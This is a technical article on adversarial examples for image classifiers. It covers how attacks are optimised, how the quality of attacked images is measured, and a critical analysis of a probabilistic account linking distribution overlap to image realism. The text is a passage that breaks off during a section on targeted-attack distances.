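# Image quality of adversarial examples and its relation to the data distribution

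## How adversarial images are made and how their quality is judged

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that an image classifier labels it wrongly, while people still see what it originally showed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that hardly perceptible changes could make a neural network label various unrelated photographs "ostrich". Researchers have since built many kinds of attack, and the resulting images vary greatly in quality. Some look unaltered, while others look grainy or oddly coloured, or seem to show something between two objects. This variation may depend partly on the data distribution, the probability distribution that researchers assume natural images come from, and partly on the classifier under attack.

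### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, are points in 268,203 dimensions at the resolution that Inception v3, a common network, accepts. The difference between two images can be measured as the distance between their points.

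A neural network classifier takes an image and returns a probability for every class. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value. The sign of each slope shows whether raising or lowering that value slightly would increase the loss, and its size shows how steeply. Each small change has very little effect, but the effects of several thousand changes, all chosen to raise the loss, add up.

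### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues framed the attack as a search for the closest image with the wrong label. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker solves:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel value between 0 and 1

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, D some measure of distance, C the label that the classifier assigns, and t the target class. An attack that must reach one chosen t is a targeted attack; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The condition on the label is awkward, because a label jumps abruptly from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. Both papers therefore relax the problem and trade distance against a loss:

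minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

The function f falls as the classifier comes closer to labeling the image as t, and c sets how much weight f gets. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails. If c is too large, the first steps move the image toward the target class regardless of distance, and it ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the distance grew as c increased. They search for the smallest c that works.

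The choice of f also affects distortion. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions and found that the worst produced three times as much distortion as the best, so some of the damage in published adversarial images comes simply from a poorly designed search. Their preferred f compares the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes, and a parameter κ lets the attacker require a minimum margin between them. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) recasts the same weighted sum as a product of two probability distributions, one favouring the target class and one favouring closeness to the original.

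A second formulation fixes the distance in advance. The attacker chooses a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and raises the loss as far as possible within it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
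2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its slope.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and return to the second step.

Each round computes x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where x is now the current image and Π pulls the result back within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. A targeted version lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

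PGD is also used in adversarial training, the usual way to make a robust classifier. At each training step, Mądry and colleagues use PGD to attack a batch of images against the current network, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels. The aim is to find weights that minimize the worst loss within the budget, averaged over the data distribution. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary classifier, which had the same architecture but was trained only on unaltered images. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

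### Fidelity and realism

"Image quality" here covers both fidelity and realism. Fidelity is how closely an altered image keeps the look and content of its original. Realism is how much it looks like a natural image, regardless of its source. In *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, Clements and Lao (2022) treat the two as independent directions, but they call closeness to the original "composition" and natural appearance "fidelity". They argue that limiting pixel changes gives some protection to the original's content and much less to natural appearance.

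An adversarial image can be very close to its original and still contain noise that no camera would produce. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) attacked ImageNet photographs with five algorithms, four of them at four budgets each, mostly from 1 to 8 on the 255 scale. They trained a second network to identify the algorithm and budget from the perturbation alone, and it was right 99.4% of the time. When they had only the attacked image, they compressed it as a JPEG, subtracted the result from the image and classified the difference, with about 85% accuracy. The altered images therefore contain a regular pattern that depends on the attack, even at budgets where people would struggle to notice any change.

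Clements and Lao point out that noise harms image quality most in areas of low variation, such as a clear sky. They had 86 people rate images made to fool a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Ordinary PGD images averaged 3.87. A variant that steers changes away from smooth areas averaged 2.90, but its average pixel error was also smaller, which may explain part of the improvement.

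An image can also be realistic without being faithful to the original. If a photograph of a dog is replaced with a photograph of a cat, the result is perfectly realistic but has no fidelity. It is no longer an adversarial example either, since "cat" is now the right label. Attacks built on image generators can lose fidelity in a similar way. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such attack, ACA, in effect produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

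### What the measures capture and what they miss

Most attacks measure distance with a pixel norm. The L0 norm counts altered pixels, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. All of them compare images position by position, so they can differ from human perception. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift produces a large norm even though people hardly notice it, while removing a few important edges can change what people see and still produce a small norm.

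The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows in the two images. The brightness term is (2m₁m₂ + η) / (m₁² + m₂² + η), where m₁ and m₂ are the mean values in the two windows and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It equals 1 when the means are equal and falls as they diverge. The contrast term has the same form, with standard deviations in place of means. The structure term is the covariance of the windows divided by the product of their standard deviations, again with η added. SSIM is the product of the three terms. It detects a loss of texture or edges that an average pixel error would obscure, but it compares matching positions, so a shifted image scores badly.

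*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) compared SSIM and pixel norms with human judgment. Eighteen people saw 360 adversarial images beside their twelve originals and rated how annoying the damage was. SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.939 with their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, while L∞ had only 0.645. But L2 reached 0.958, slightly above SSIM, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that pixel norms are unsuitable. All six attacks added noise to pixels, at strengths from invisible to ruinous, and over such a range almost any measure that grows with the amount of noise should rank images well.

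LPIPS is a learned measure that compares images using a neural network's internal activations instead of pixels. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes it, LPIPS feeds both images through the network, scales the activations at each position to unit length, and compares them using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It matches those judgements well on everyday distortions, but it is vulnerable to adversarial changes because the network inside it is. In *E-LPIPS* (2019), the researchers altered an image to move it toward a quite different one, while holding its LPIPS distance from the original at the level of a slightly noisy copy. The result looked nothing like a slightly noisy copy. They also produced large LPIPS distances with visually small changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse such measures'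 rankings of which of two images is closer to a third. An attacker who optimises against LPIPS can therefore get a good score for a poor-quality image.

All of these measures require the original image and assess fidelity to it. No-reference quality models predict the rating a person would give an image from that image alone, usually after training on photographs with blur, noise or compression damage. They can detect grain, but not whether a clean picture still shows what the original showed. Adversarial noise may also differ from the damage in their training photographs.

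Two further measures come from research on image generators and score whole sets of images. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. It is a poor test for adversarial images because a confident wrong label raises the score as much as a confident right one. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between two Gaussian distributions, one fitted to neural network features of a real set and the other to those of an altered set. FID comes closer to measuring realism, but an altered set can match the real set's overall statistics even if its individual images look wrong.

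Fazlija and colleagues tested a Fréchet distance of this sort, using features from a newer network, against human ratings of six attacks on a robust ImageNet classifier. The two rankings were almost reversed. NCF, a recolouring attack, had the best distance (147) but the worst human rating, while AdvPP, the diffusion-based attack of Zhang and colleagues, had the worst distance (1,865) but the best rating. Some of this is probably an artefact, because Fréchet distances come out too high on small sets and AdvPP fooled the classifier on only about 240 of 2,966 images, against roughly 2,700 for NCF. The kernel distance, a related measure whose usual estimator lacks that bias, ranked AdvPP ahead of NCF. It is safer to conclude that Fréchet distances cannot be used to compare attacks with very different success rates, and that a low distance does not prove that individual images look real.

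Human ratings remain the standard, but they depend on the question raters are asked. Fezza and colleagues measured fidelity by asking how damaged an image looked compared with a visible original. Fazlija and colleagues measured realism by showing 346 people single images, real and altered, and having them rate each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Every attack failed their equivalence test, which allowed a gap of no more than 0.2 between the ratings of altered and real images. Even AdvPP averaged −0.52, while the real photographs in the same sessions averaged 0.59. Those photographs had scored around 0.9 to 1.0 alongside four of the other attacks, so better fakes also made people doubt real pictures, and a rating of altered images means little without the rating of real images from the same sessions. Of 15 measures that use the original image, even the most consistent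 rarely correlated above 0.3 with these ratings. The earlier study found correlations above 0.9, but its raters judged fidelity rather than realism, and its attacks added noise, while the later ones recoloured, smoothed or redrew images.

### Natural images and the classifier's class region

Judging realism requires an account of what natural images are. They are usually treated as draws from a data distribution, either for all images or for one class. Density is how much probability the distribution places around a given image, and it is high near ordinary photographs and close to zero near random static. What counts as natural depends on the collection. Fazlija and colleagues define a successful attack relative to the source of the originals, so an altered ImageNet picture may keep the low resolution and poor lighting common in ImageNet without this counting against it.

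Almost every point in a 3,072-dimensional pixel space looks like static. Researchers often assume that natural images lie near a much lower-dimensional set, the image manifold, because photographs vary in comparatively few ways: the object, its pose, the light, the camera angle. Tilting the camera moves an image along the manifold, perhaps a long way in pixel distance, while adding faint grain moves it a short distance off the manifold. The size of a change in a pixel norm therefore doesn't show whether the image has left the manifold. Real images need not lie exactly on any such surface.

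A classifier's class region, the set of all inputs it confidently assigns to a class, differs from the set of natural images of that class. In an example from Fezza and colleagues, Inception v3 correctly labels a photograph of a polar bear with 85.8% confidence, but labels an almost identical altered copy "dishwasher" with 100% confidence. The copy is inside the classifier's dishwasher region but far from any natural picture of a dishwasher. Carlini and Wagner's digit classifier labelled an all-black image "1" and an all-white one "8". Training constrains a classifier mainly near its training images, which are sparse among all possible images.

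An attack only has to move an image into the region that the classifier assigns to the target class. Whether the resulting image is also near natural images of that class depends on how much the region overlaps with the set of those natural images, and on which part of the region is closest to the original image.

### When the damage becomes visible

A competent attack on an ordinary classifier usually leaves no visible damage. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 on ImageNet with changes so small that the largest change to any pixel in an image averaged about one level out of 255. The average was about two and a half levels when the target was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got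 51% right, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero.

Adversarial changes become visible when the attack has to alter the image more. This can happen because the attacker allows a larger perturbation budget, wants a high-confidence misclassification, or chooses a target class that is hard to reach. In Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks on MNIST, for example, getting a 7 classified as a 6 was one of the few cases where the change was easy to see. With a large enough budget, the definition of an adversarial example no longer applies. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier or person could recognize.

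With robust classifiers, fooling the network conflicts with preserving the image's meaning at much smaller distances. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network. At a strength where people still read 88.4% of the altered digits as the original, only 25.3% of the attacks succeeded. When they raised the strength until most images just fooled the network, PGD changed the digits so much that they lost their original meaning. Another attack, which used a Gaussian distance distribution, left shadows of a second digit across the first, and many of its 1s fully took on the shape of the target digit. Sampling from the same network without an original image produces clearly legible digits.

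## An argument from probability: adversarial images as a compromise between two distributions

An attack on a robust MNIST classifier can leave the shadow of one digit across another. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik interpret such an image as a compromise between two distributions, one favouring the target class and the other favouring closeness to the original image. A sample from the product of the two may partly resemble samples from each. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extends this account to image quality, claiming that when the two distributions hardly overlap, images from the overlap tend to be poor. The account follows from the usual attack objective by simple algebra, but the claim about quality needs several further assumptions, which are harder to defend.

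### From attack objective to distribution

The derivation starts from the relaxed objective that trades distance against a loss. Let x now stand for the altered image and x_ori for the original, and give each term its own weight:

L(x) = c₁ · D(x_ori, x) + c₂ · f(x)

As before, f is the attack loss for the target class t. Most attacks search for the image with the lowest L. Langevin sampling follows the same gradient downhill but adds random noise at every step:

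x′ = Π(x − (s²/2) · ∇L(x) + s · z)

Here s sets the step size, z is fresh Gaussian noise for every pixel value, and Π clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The image keeps changing because of the noise, but after many small steps the procedure visits each kind of image with a stable frequency, and these frequencies form a probability distribution.

The distribution can be derived for an image with a single pixel, whose value is x. The gradient moves probability toward lower L at a rate proportional to p(x) · L′(x), where p is the density and L′ is the slope of L. The noise spreads probability from values where the density is high to values where it is low, at a rate proportional to the slope p′(x). In the long run the two flows cancel, so p′(x) = −p(x) · L′(x). The solution is p(x) ∝ exp(−L(x)), where ∝ means "proportional to" and the omitted constant makes the total probability 1. The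 same result holds for any number of pixels. L acts as an energy, so images with lower L have higher probability.

Writing out L splits this density into two factors:

exp(−L(x)) = exp(−c₂ · f(x)) · exp(−c₁ · D(x_ori, x))

After scaling to a total probability of 1, the first factor is the victim distribution, p_vic, and the second is the distance distribution, p_dis. Langevin sampling on the attack objective therefore draws from an adversarial distribution:

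p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

An attack that minimises L looks for the peak of p_adv rather than sampling from it. A fixed perturbation budget corresponds to a p_dis that is constant within the budget and zero outside it.

The peak of a distribution can look quite different from a random draw. A draw from a Gaussian with spread σ around a CIFAR-10 picture changes each of the 3,072 values by roughly σ, so it almost always lies about 55σ from the centre. Exact Langevin samples should therefore contain noise that doesn't help fool the classifier. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) treat their sampler as exact in their proofs, but run it with a gradient step of 0.3 and a noise scale of 0.001. Langevin sampling with that step size needs a noise scale of about 0.77, so their procedure is close to plain minimisation. This is probably fortunate, because their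 p_dis has a spread of about 1.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and exact draws from it would look like static.

### What each distribution favours

With squared L2 distance, p_dis ∝ exp(−c₁ · ‖x − x_ori‖²), which is a Gaussian centred on the original with variance 1/(2c₁) for every pixel value. L1 distance gives a Laplace distribution instead. Any choice of distance is an assumption about which changes leave an image similar. The Gaussian assigns the same density to all changes of equal L2 length, whether they add faint grain everywhere or erase a dog's eye.

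The shape of p_vic depends on the loss. If f is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for t, then

p_vic(x) ∝ P(t | x)^c₂

p_vic is the classifier's confidence in the target class, raised to a power and normalized over all possible images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that it is a proper density for untargeted attacks. Pixel values are bounded, so a continuous loss has a maximum and the total is finite. The same reasoning covers targeted attacks. Without bounds on pixel values, a classifier could be confident over an infinite region, and no constant would bring the total probability to 1.

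If the attacker demands no extra margin, Carlini and Wagner's loss is zero wherever the target class has the highest logit. p_vic is then constant across that region, so a good photograph of the target and a patch of static with the same label have equal density. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik chose this loss for MNIST because it weakens the shadow of the target digit. For ImageNet they used cross-entropy, which pushes the classifier toward higher confidence.

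### A generative model in place of the Gaussian

Any distribution that favours images resembling the original can serve as p_dis, including one learned from examples by a generative model. For each MNIST digit, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik train an energy-based model, a network that outputs an energy for any image, on copies of that digit that they have shifted, rotated and warped by randomly moving a 5 × 5 grid of control points. Their choice of alterations reflects their judgement about how a 7 can change and still be a 7. For ImageNet, they take a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small denoising steps, and fine-tune it on the original photograph alone.

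Sampling from the product requires only its score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the image. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the two scores simply add:

∇ log p_adv(x) = −c · ∇f(x) − ∇E(x)

E is the energy of the generative model, and c is the weight on the classifier's loss, with the weight on distance now fixed at 1. The normalising constants drop out because they don't depend on x. In a diffusion model with T steps, each step receives 1/T of the classifier's influence. The model estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, and the gradient of f at that estimate shifts the average result of the next step. This approximation works when each step adds little noise. The attacker can also start from a partly noised copy of the original, which preserves more of its content.

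Some of the quality of the published MNIST examples comes from selection among the draws from p_adv. The researchers discard every draw that fails to fool the classifier, rank the rest by a second classifier's probability for the original digit, and keep the lowest-energy images from the top of that ranking.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose a single number describes each image, with the original at 0 and the target class centred at 6. Let p_dis and p_vic be Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 6. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian, whose peak is the average of the two centres weighted by the inverse of their variances. The variances here are equal, so the peak is midway, at 3. At that point, each density is exp(−3²/2) = exp(−4.5), or about 1%, of its maximum, so even the best compromise fits both distributions poorly.

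With real images, the same average applies to each pixel value separately, producing a blend of the original and a picture of the target. This blend resembles the shadows in the MNIST examples, although a real p_vic is not Gaussian.

Widening p_dis to a spread of 3 (variance 9) moves the peak of the product to 6 / (1 + 1/9) = 5.4. At that point, p_vic is at exp(−0.6²/2) = 84% of its maximum, and p_dis is at exp(−5.4²/18) = 20% of its maximum. The overlap, measured as the integral of the product of the two densities, grows about 600-fold.

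But the new peak is further from the original, at 5.4 instead of 3. An image at 5.4 would have less than a millionth of the maximum density under the narrow p_dis. It has 20% under the wide one because the wide one applies a looser standard of similarity. Whether that standard is reasonable depends on whether the extra width covers other views of the same dog or pictures that nobody would connect with the dog.

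### The overlap argument

Zhang, Ding and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Robust classifiers can generate high-quality images of a target class, so their p_vic concentrates on images that show that class.
2. The original shows something else, so a p_dis centred on it overlaps very little with p_vic.
3. Since p_adv is proportional to the product, adversarial examples come from this small overlap.
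4. "High-quality images rarely appear in low-density regions of the distribution", so these examples tend to be of lower quality.

Their remedy is to widen p_dis by replacing the single original image with a concept, such as one particular corgi in many poses and places. They started from DreamBooth, which has five or six photographs of each of 30 objects. For 26 of the objects, they used an image generator to produce 30 more pictures from varied prompts written by a language model. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on each set to obtain p_dis. The earlier single-image attack is the special case in which the set contains one image.

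The argument predicts poor images mainly for attacks on robust classifiers. Invisible changes can fool an ordinary classifier, so its p_vic is already high very close to the original image.

Yet the main experiments attack an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. In a further experiment, the single-image attack reached its target 61% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 59% against the ordinary one. If adversarial training shrinks the overlap as much as assumed, the rate should probably have fallen. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because an attack that redraws the image with a diffusion model can make much larger changes than a pixel attack.

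### What the theorem proves

To show that a wider p_dis comes closer to p_vic, Zhang, Ding and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)]

E_p is the average over draws from p. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if p often produces images that have very low density under q. Swapping p and q usually changes the value.

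Their Theorem 1 concerns distance distributions of the form

q(x) = exp(−β · D(x, μ)) / Z(β)

where μ is the centre and Z(β) the normalising constant. The parameter β controls how quickly density falls with distance, so a small β means a wide distribution. For squared distance, β is 1/(2σ²). According to the theorem, KL(p ‖ q) increases with β whenever

E_p[D(x, μ)] > E_q[D(x, μ)]

Only the terms β · E_p[D(x, μ)] and log Z(β) of the divergence depend on β. Their derivatives with respect to β are E_p[D(x, μ)] and −E_q[D(x, μ)], so the divergence increases with β when E_p[D(x, μ)] is larger than E_q[D(x, μ)].

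In the application, p is p_vic and q is p_dis. The condition then requires images from p_vic to lie further from the original, on average, than images from p_dis. Zhang, Ding and colleagues argue that this is always true in an attack, because otherwise p_dis would no longer favour images close to the original. When the condition holds, lowering β reduces the divergence.

The one-dimensional example satisfies the condition until the variance of p_dis reaches 37, the average squared distance of p_vic's draws from 0. The divergence falls from 18 at spread 1 to 2.7 at spread 3, and reaches its minimum of 1.8 at spread 6.08. At that spread, the density of p_dis at the centre of the target class is 61% of its density at the original, so p_dis hardly measures similarity any more. The theorem gives no reason to stop widening p_dis earlier.

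It also compares distributions that share a centre and a distance function and differ only in β. A model of a corgi in many settings differs from a model of one photograph in less regular ways. Suppose the example had a second dimension, in which both distributions are centred at 0 with spread 1. Widening p_dis to spread 3 in only the second dimension raises the divergence from 18 to about 18.7. New poses and backgrounds bring p_dis closer to p_vic only if some of them lead toward images that the classifier assigns to the target.

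### The measurement runs in the other direction

For their test on real models, Zhang, Ding and colleagues estimate KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic), while the theorem is about KL(p_vic ‖ p_dis). The reason is practical, since they can easily draw images from p_dis. Written out for a targeted attack, the divergence they estimate is:

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) = −H(p_dis) + c · E_dis[f(x)] + log Z_vic

H is the entropy of p_dis and is larger for wider distributions. E_dis[f(x)] is the average attack loss on images drawn from p_dis, and Z_vic is the normalising constant of p_vic. Nobody can compute Z_vic for a real network, but it cancels in a comparison of two distance distributions for the same classifier and target.

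Widening p_dis raises its entropy, which can lower this divergence even if its images come no closer to fooling the classifier. The effect can be very large for images. Widening a Gaussian by 5% in each of 268,203 dimensions, the size of an Inception v3 input, adds about 13,000 to its entropy.

The two directions can also disagree, as they do in the one-dimensional example:

| Spread of p_dis | Peak of product | p_vic at peak | p_dis at peak | KL(p_vic ‖ p_dis) | KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) |
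|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1% | 1% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 84% | 20% | 2.7 | 20.9 |
| 6.08 | 5.8 | 99% | 63% | 1.8 | 34.2 |

The measured direction penalises samples from p_dis that land where p_vic is almost zero, and a wide p_dis produces many of these on the far side of the original image. The penalty is especially severe when p_vic is Gaussian. If a real classifier's loss levels off far from the target region, the entropy gained from a wider p_dis can outweigh the penalty.

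The estimates favoured the concept models. For all 26 objects, the concept model had a lower divergence than the single-image model when averaged over 30 target classes, and the average difference ranged from 219 to 12,402. For four objects, the reported spread was larger than the average difference.

The classifier probably accounts for little of this. With the attacks' weight of c = 30, a target to which the network gives a one-in-a-million probability adds only about 414 to the divergence. Differences of several thousand must then come mostly from the density terms, which do not involve the classifier.

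A correction to those density terms makes the result even harder to interpret. The researchers subtract each image's log density under the pretrained diffusion model, which they use to represent visual detail that both fine-tuned models share. They assume that this log density has the same average for both models, in which case the correction changes nothing on average. But they acknowledge that the assumption may not hold perfectly, and if it doesn't, the estimate is no longer the difference they set out to measure.

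After the correction, each model's density term equals the KL divergence between that model and the pretrained one. The estimates could therefore be negative mainly because a model fine-tuned on 30 varied pictures stays closer to the pretrained model than one fine-tuned on a single picture does. That difference would exist whichever classifier was attacked.

A separate problem arises when comparing classifiers, because Z_vic no longer cancels. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir encountered this problem when they tried to train classifiers by pushing p_dis and p_vic apart. They consider an untargeted attack, where p_vic assigns higher probability to images with a high loss for the correct label. Raising the divergence near the original could then also raise Z_vic, which adds up the classifier's vulnerability over all possible images. They therefore subtract log Z_vic and prove that the remaining quantity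 yields a lower bound on the probability that the classifier correctly classifies a random draw from p_dis.

The remainder is a fixed entropy term plus the average loss on images near the original. It concerns how often nearby images fool the classifier, not how they look. The estimates for a fixed classifier also cannot show whether robust training reduces the overlap.

### Small overlap and poor realism

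The premise that good images rarely appear in low-density regions "of the distribution" does not specify which distribution. It can hardly be p_adv, because p_adv is scaled to a total probability of 1 and so has high-density regions however small the overlap between p_vic and p_dis is. A sampler draws from the best compromise available between the two. If the premise refers to p_vic and p_dis, the argument still has to link low density under them to poor image quality, because neither has to be the distribution of natural images.

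Suppose the one-dimensional example also includes a third distribution, of natural images, which cluster at 0, 3 and 6. The first compromise, at 3, has only 1% of the maximum density under both p_vic and p_dis, but it is realistic. The second, at 5.4, has far higher densities under both, but may fall into a gap where no natural images exist. A photograph of a dog beside a cat is an example of the first kind, because it is an unusual picture of either animal but still a natural image.

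A Gaussian p_dis is a particularly poor guide to realism. It assigns nearly the maximum density to slightly grainy copies of the original and almost none to a second photograph of the same dog taken a moment later. The argument is more plausible when p_dis is a diffusion model fine-tuned on real photographs, since low density under such a model might indicate an unnatural image, though this would need to be tested.

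Lower divergence can also reduce fidelity to the original image. Suppose p_vic concentrated entirely on natural pictures of the target class. Every image that fooled the classifier would then show the target, so people would agree with the label and there would be no adversarial examples. Moving p_dis toward this p_vic would make the images more realistic, but only by turning them into pictures of the target class. If p_dis matched p_vic exactly, the divergence would be zero and no trace of the original would remain.

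An attack can produce a recognisable corgi that the classifier labels "goldfish" only if the goldfish region contains pictures that people see as corgis. The concept-based attack therefore works only to the extent that p_vic does not concentrate on real goldfish, contrary to the premise about robust classifiers. A wider p_dis may help simply because it includes many more natural-looking corgi pictures, and the classifier is likely to be wrong about some of them. This explanation is simpler than the one Zhang, Ding and colleagues give.

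## Measured distances: how the starting image and the target class set the size of the change

The overlap argument assumes that an image of one class lies far from the images a robust classifier accepts as another. Two distances are relevant to this assumption. The first is from the original image to a natural image of the target class, and the second is from the original to the nearest image that the classifier gives the target label. If the second distance is much shorter, an attack can succeed long before the image has visibly changed. Both distances also depend on the original image, since some images need much smaller changes than others.

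### How far apart the classes lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They measured distance in the L∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine classes.

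| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of test and training images | Closest training pair ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet stands out mainly because its budget is so small. With the CIFAR-10 budget, its ratio would be about 6.

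In all four datasets, the closest two images from different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart, so no altered image can be within budget of both. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists for any data with this property. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the class whose images are nearest. Changing an original image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. The researchers also trained standard networks with access to the test images, and one reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That access makes this an unfair test of a defence, but the result suggests that the usual architectures can represent a robust classifier.

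Separated classes can still be hard to classify. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class yet closer to one of them than to the rest of its own, in which case a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image gets it wrong. *OCCAM* (2024) extends the measurements to the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but it compares network features instead of pixels and reports only that the distances are typically above zero. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, notes that researchers have no standard way to measure separation.

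All these figures come from finite collections. A larger collection would contain closer pairs, and the full distribution of animal photographs surely includes some that could pass for either a cat or a dog. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, arguing only that such images are too rare to appear in the test sets.

The budget can also be expressed as a straight-line (L2) distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the most the budget allows, moves the image an L2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two images chosen at random are typically about √(2 × 0.25² × 3,072) ≈ 20 apart. The largest allowed change is therefore about an eleventh of the typical distance between two random images. The closest pairs are nearer than 20, but we can't tell how much nearer from the L∞ figures, because two images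 that differ by 0.212 at one value may be almost equal everywhere else.

### How far away the wrong label is

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) trained DCGAN on CIFAR-10. DCGAN is an early image generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture. For each generated picture, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, first without restriction and then requiring a plausible result, meaning one that DCGAN could also have produced. They report the 25th percentile of these changes as a fraction of the typical image norm, so a quarter of the pictures needed a smaller change.

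For an ordinary VGG network, the unrestricted change was 0.023% of the norm and the restricted change was 0.48%, about 21 times as large. For an ordinary wide ResNet, the changes were 0.020% and 0.59%, a ratio of about 30. Adversarial training of the same architecture reduced the ratio to about 4, mostly by increasing the unrestricted change tenfold, to 0.20%, while the restricted change rose only to 0.83%.

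Even the changes restricted to the generator's range are tiny. The distance between two random CIFAR-10 pictures is of the same order as the norm of a picture, so a change of half a percent of the norm cannot turn a ship into a frog. It produces nearly the same picture, which the network labels differently. The generator's range evidently contains mislabelled pictures much closer to the original than any natural image of another class. However, DCGAN's pictures are crude, and some may be ambiguous even before the change.

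Fawzi and colleagues prove that the factor of 21 can be reduced by modifying the classifier so that the unrestricted change is at least half as long as the restricted one. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce and labels that picture.

Adversarial training, the more practical remedy, still leaves classifiers open to many invisible changes. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports that imperceptible changes fooled a robust CIFAR-10 classifier from a public leaderboard on more than 95% of images. The paper also reports that such classifiers are more than 60% accurate when changes stay within the standard budget, so many of the imperceptible changes were presumably larger than that budget.

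### What a chosen target adds

The class that a targeted attack must reach may be further away than the nearest wrong class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this extra distance at several image sizes. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten AI image generators made a picture. They shrank each picture to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which kept the content the same while the number of dimensions grew from 12,288 to 480,000.

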